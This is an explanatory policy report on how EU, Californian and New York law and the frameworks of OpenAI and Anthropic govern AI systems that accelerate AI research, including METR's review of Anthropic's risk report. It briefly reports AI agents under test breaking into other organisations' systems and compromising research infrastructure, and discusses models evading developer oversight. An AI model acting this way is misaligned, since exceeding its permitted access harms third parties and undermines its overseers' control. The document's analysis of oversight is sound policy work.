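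### Naming the teacher

Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the European Commission. The template has a section on synthetic data, where providers must say whether they trained on AI-generated data, what kinds of data these were, and which models produced them.

The summary would name the teacher, which could help an investigator trace a hidden trait to it. It would have helped less in the invented example of the faulty filter, because it wouldn't show that the filter had deleted 9,000 warnings.

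Providers don't have to state what share of their training data was synthetic. They give the size of the dataset only in broad bands, and for text the top band starts at 10 trillion tokens. A model trained on 1% synthetic data and one trained on 60% could therefore have much the same summary. Companies argued during the drafting that detailed summaries would reveal trade secrets. A precise recipe for synthetic data is worth protecting, but a percentage would reveal far less.

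### Models that stay inside the company

An AI developer's newest model may work on its successor for months before any customer sees it. It is unclear whether the AI Act applies during those months, partly because of two exemptions.

One exemption covers AI a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. It doesn't cover a model the company also sells, but it might cover one built only to do AI research, if commercial product development counts as scientific research. The other exemption covers research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. A company could argue that this includes everything its AI agents do to build a successor until its release.

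In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems. The Commission then asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations. According to The Next Web, some lawyers think the Act doesn't apply to such tests because of its research exemption.

In *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (June 2026), Matteo Pistillo sets out arguments for and against applying the Act to AI systems that companies use internally. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU. It can also apply to a company elsewhere if people in the EU use what its system produces. For example, it might apply if an agent in California writes code that ends up in a product sold in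 France.

The rules for general-purpose models refer mainly to putting a model on the market. The preamble adds that a model can be exempt if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product and don't affect anyone's rights. Anthropic would have trouble arguing that Claude's work is inessential, because Claude writes most of the code the company merges. But a preamble only guides how courts read the articles, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before release. No court has yet decided between these readings.

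The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, partly addresses the use of AI to build AI. Signatories assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, with lighter evaluations at set points during development. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities they should consider. But the full report to the EU's AI Office is due when the model goes on the market, and by then the model may already have helped to build its successor.

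Signatories can also read these commitments narrowly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with the EU and California rules, applies to released models. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks from a model getting around oversight.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that includes how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also review their safeguards before using a model extensively internally.

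A large developer must also send California's emergency services office a summary of any such risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. If a company's models are improving twice as fast as before, three months brings as much progress as six months used to.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments agreed with the governor brought it close to California's law, including on internal use, but gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had also covered some models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. This was an unusual attempt to regulate models based on which model was used to train them.

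Neither state requires a company to say how much of its research AI does. California defines catastrophic risk by events such as mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, and by causes such as a model evading its developer's control. A company whose AI agents did nearly all its research might have almost nothing to report if there were no sign of such a danger.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, January 2026) describes three gaps in how American and European rules treated internal use in 2025. First, the scope of the rules is ambiguous, so an internal model may fall outside them. Second, companies assess a model at one point in time, but an internal model keeps changing as staff retrain it and give it new tools and permissions. Third, regulators know only what companies tell them about internal models.

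The three gaps make one another worse. Suppose a company assesses an agent in March, when it can only propose code, and in April lets it merge code and start training runs. The March assessment is now out of date, but a regulator who has never heard of the agent can't ask for a new one.

Some of the ambiguity has a reasonable purpose. If a company had to assess every experimental model that a few researchers try for an afternoon, it would spend a lot on models that never matter. A rule could instead apply once a model is available to most of a company's staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used that date for Anthropic's unreleased models.

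### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Companies wrote their own rules on AI research before legislators did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The developer can change the framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

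The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI requires stronger security at that level.

OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can fully automate AI research. The sign of this could be either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), with that pace lasting several months. OpenAI would then halt development until it had worked out what safeguards such a model needs.

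Anthropic has redefined its threshold more than once. In March 2025 it split it into two levels, according to Anthropic's record of changes. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the upper one if it could dramatically accelerate progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in effect since July, makes the idea of dramatic acceleration more exact. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, two things must be true:

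1. Progress in capabilities is, or Anthropic expects it to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI doing the research and not to growth in computing or other inputs.

The two companies' thresholds are far apart. OpenAI's example implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. It would take ten weeks at Anthropic's threshold and four at OpenAI's Critical level.

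According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The current policy relies heavily on published risk reports, some of which outsiders review.

### A report that said "not yet"

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which reviewed the report, also read a private version in which Anthropic was less certain. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. METR thought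 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In November, METR judged that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Around the same time, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

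People can accept the same measurements and still disagree about this, because they can use different baselines. METR's later estimate that the pace of progress had about doubled by October is relative to the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If the fastest earlier stretch was 20% above that average, twice the average would be only 2/1.2, or about 1.67, times the fastest rate.

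The second part of the definition is also open to interpretation. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, AI's share of the increase would bring it to 1.8 times the old rate. This meets the threshold if AI only has to be the main cause, but not if AI alone has to account for the full doubling.

Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking either point. Brinsa quotes METR's comment that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them on commercial grounds.

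Even so, the review improved on what came before. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that the staff survey behind Anthropic's February report covered only 16 people. Anthropic also let outsiders see that its August report was less candid than its private one, which a company seeking only reassurance would not have done.

The weakness of any such threshold is that the company writes it, measures itself against it and decides what happens next. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calls the rules "serious but not literal". A company that expects to exceed its own threshold has an obvious reason to change it. In Anthropic's defence, a definition written before anyone had seen AI accelerate research was likely to need revision, and the current one is at least specific enough for METR to disagree with the company about it.

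### Requiring companies to report

Chan and colleagues argued in September 2026 that governments should consider requiring companies to report in a standard form. They found that current laws either don't adequately cover internal AI research or don't specify what companies should measure. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder.

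Much of what companies would report resembles measures Chan and other colleagues had proposed in March. Governments would also learn how a company decides to expand an agent's internal use. Auditors might work inside some companies, as inspectors do at American nuclear plants.

OpenAI supports much of this. Its September report on research acceleration said that it and other companies should be required to track publicly how close they are to recursive self-improvement. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, set out its position in more detail in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wants mandatory national rules for the handful of companies that build the most capable models, with shared measures of progress towards self-improvement. He also wants companies to warn any organisation whose protected systems their models break into during development.

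A company gains from a reporting rule if its rivals have to disclose as much as it already does. OpenAI's public policy agenda calls for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the leading models and monitor progress towards self-improvement. In return, OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks once that system exists. If Congress passed a weak reporting rule on those terms, it could override a California law that already covers internal use.

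Secrecy is a stronger objection. Anthropic's redactions suggest that the most useful evidence is also what competitors would most like to read. Chan and colleagues recommend in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that companies report confidentially to governments, which might publish only industry-wide totals. Such totals do little to protect each company's information when there are few companies. If three companies report that AI leads an average of 30% of their research, a company whose own figure is 26% knows that the other two average 32%.

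The measures are also immature. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and still thought the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. A government that relied on such a figure might react to measurement error, and a company that disliked the consequences could influence the figure, for example by changing how it sorts tasks into categories. These are good reasons to avoid automatic penalties based on one number, but weaker reasons not to collect the numbers, because shared definitions across companies would make the measures easier to compare and improve.

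Some people doubt that AI research needs special rules. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues contrast observers who expect AI research to be fully automated with others who see AI's use in research as a mundane extension of existing software. The second group should have little to fear from reporting, since figures that stayed steady would support their view.

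Others worry that testing could become a de facto licensing system. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thinks OpenAI's plan avoids this because a civilian agency would do the testing mostly in the open. He thinks the Trump administration's decision to classify its own testing process makes de facto licensing more likely. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could use badly designed controls to slow every company except one it favours.

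### Liability and limits on pace

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would go well beyond reporting. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, the act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. One Republican supports it. Two rival bills would also set up a regulator that could block dangerous models, but none of the three is law.

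The liability rule would matter most when an agent does something nobody asked for. In most American courts, a company can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen what its agent would do. If the draft removed that defence, a company whose agent broke into someone else's computers would have to pay even without proof that an employee had been careless. That would give developers a reason to keep reading their agents' work even when the law can't set a standard for how much reading is enough.

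However, developers would pay for some harms they could not have prevented, and might withhold useful models as a result. The term "unintended" is also hard to apply when a customer gives an agent a vague instruction and broad permissions, because the customer may have contributed more to the harm than the developer. A rule for third parties may not help the developer's own users, such as the man who took ibuprofen with warfarin. And no developer could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth. The draft's evaluators and limits on pace could help with such catastrophes, since they would take effect before the harm occurred.

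Limits on pace can also fall short because researchers can shift computing to other models. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted Astra, its most advanced model, to more secure systems. Over the following week, researchers used 59.2% less computing for Astra-class training but 17.2% more for other models, which offset about 85% of the fall.

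These figures imply that the other models had been using about three times as much computing as Astra, so the total fell by only about 2%. A limit on the most dangerous model might still be worthwhile, because it reduces the risk from that model. But a regulator who wanted to slow all of a company's research would have to limit all of its computing, or the company would move the work to models without a limit.

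Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If progress stayed at twice its earlier pace, companies would by then have made as much progress as they previously made in three years.

### Banning AI that improves itself

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Reason magazine reported on the bill and Casar's statement in one article, and warned in the headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

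The narrower ban would have the same problem unless its definition were very careful. AI already helps to build most of the leading models, so a ban on any AI that helps to make a better AI would stop most of the industry. A ban on only those systems that do the whole job without people would stop nothing yet because, according to Lehane, fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening today.

The effect of a ban on AI-run research would depend heavily on how much AI involvement it allowed. According to Anthropic's figures for August, a ban on research tasks that AI completes alone would have affected none of the company's work. A ban that also covered tasks AI leads would have affected 26%, and one that also covered tasks where AI does large pieces under close direction would have affected more than 90%.

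A company could also avoid a rule that covers only fully autonomous AI development by having a person approve each step. In the faulty-filter case, the junior engineer's approval would have kept the project legal without giving anyone more control. To prevent this, a law would have to count an approval only if the person understood what she approved.

Opponents add that a ban in one country would move the research to another and stop agents from working on safety problems, such as how to supervise stronger models. Supporters can answer that countries could agree on limits, and that reporting rules alone would let a government know about a dangerous process without being able to stop it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments prepare now to verify an international agreement, because progress could move too fast for ordinary lawmaking once it accelerated.
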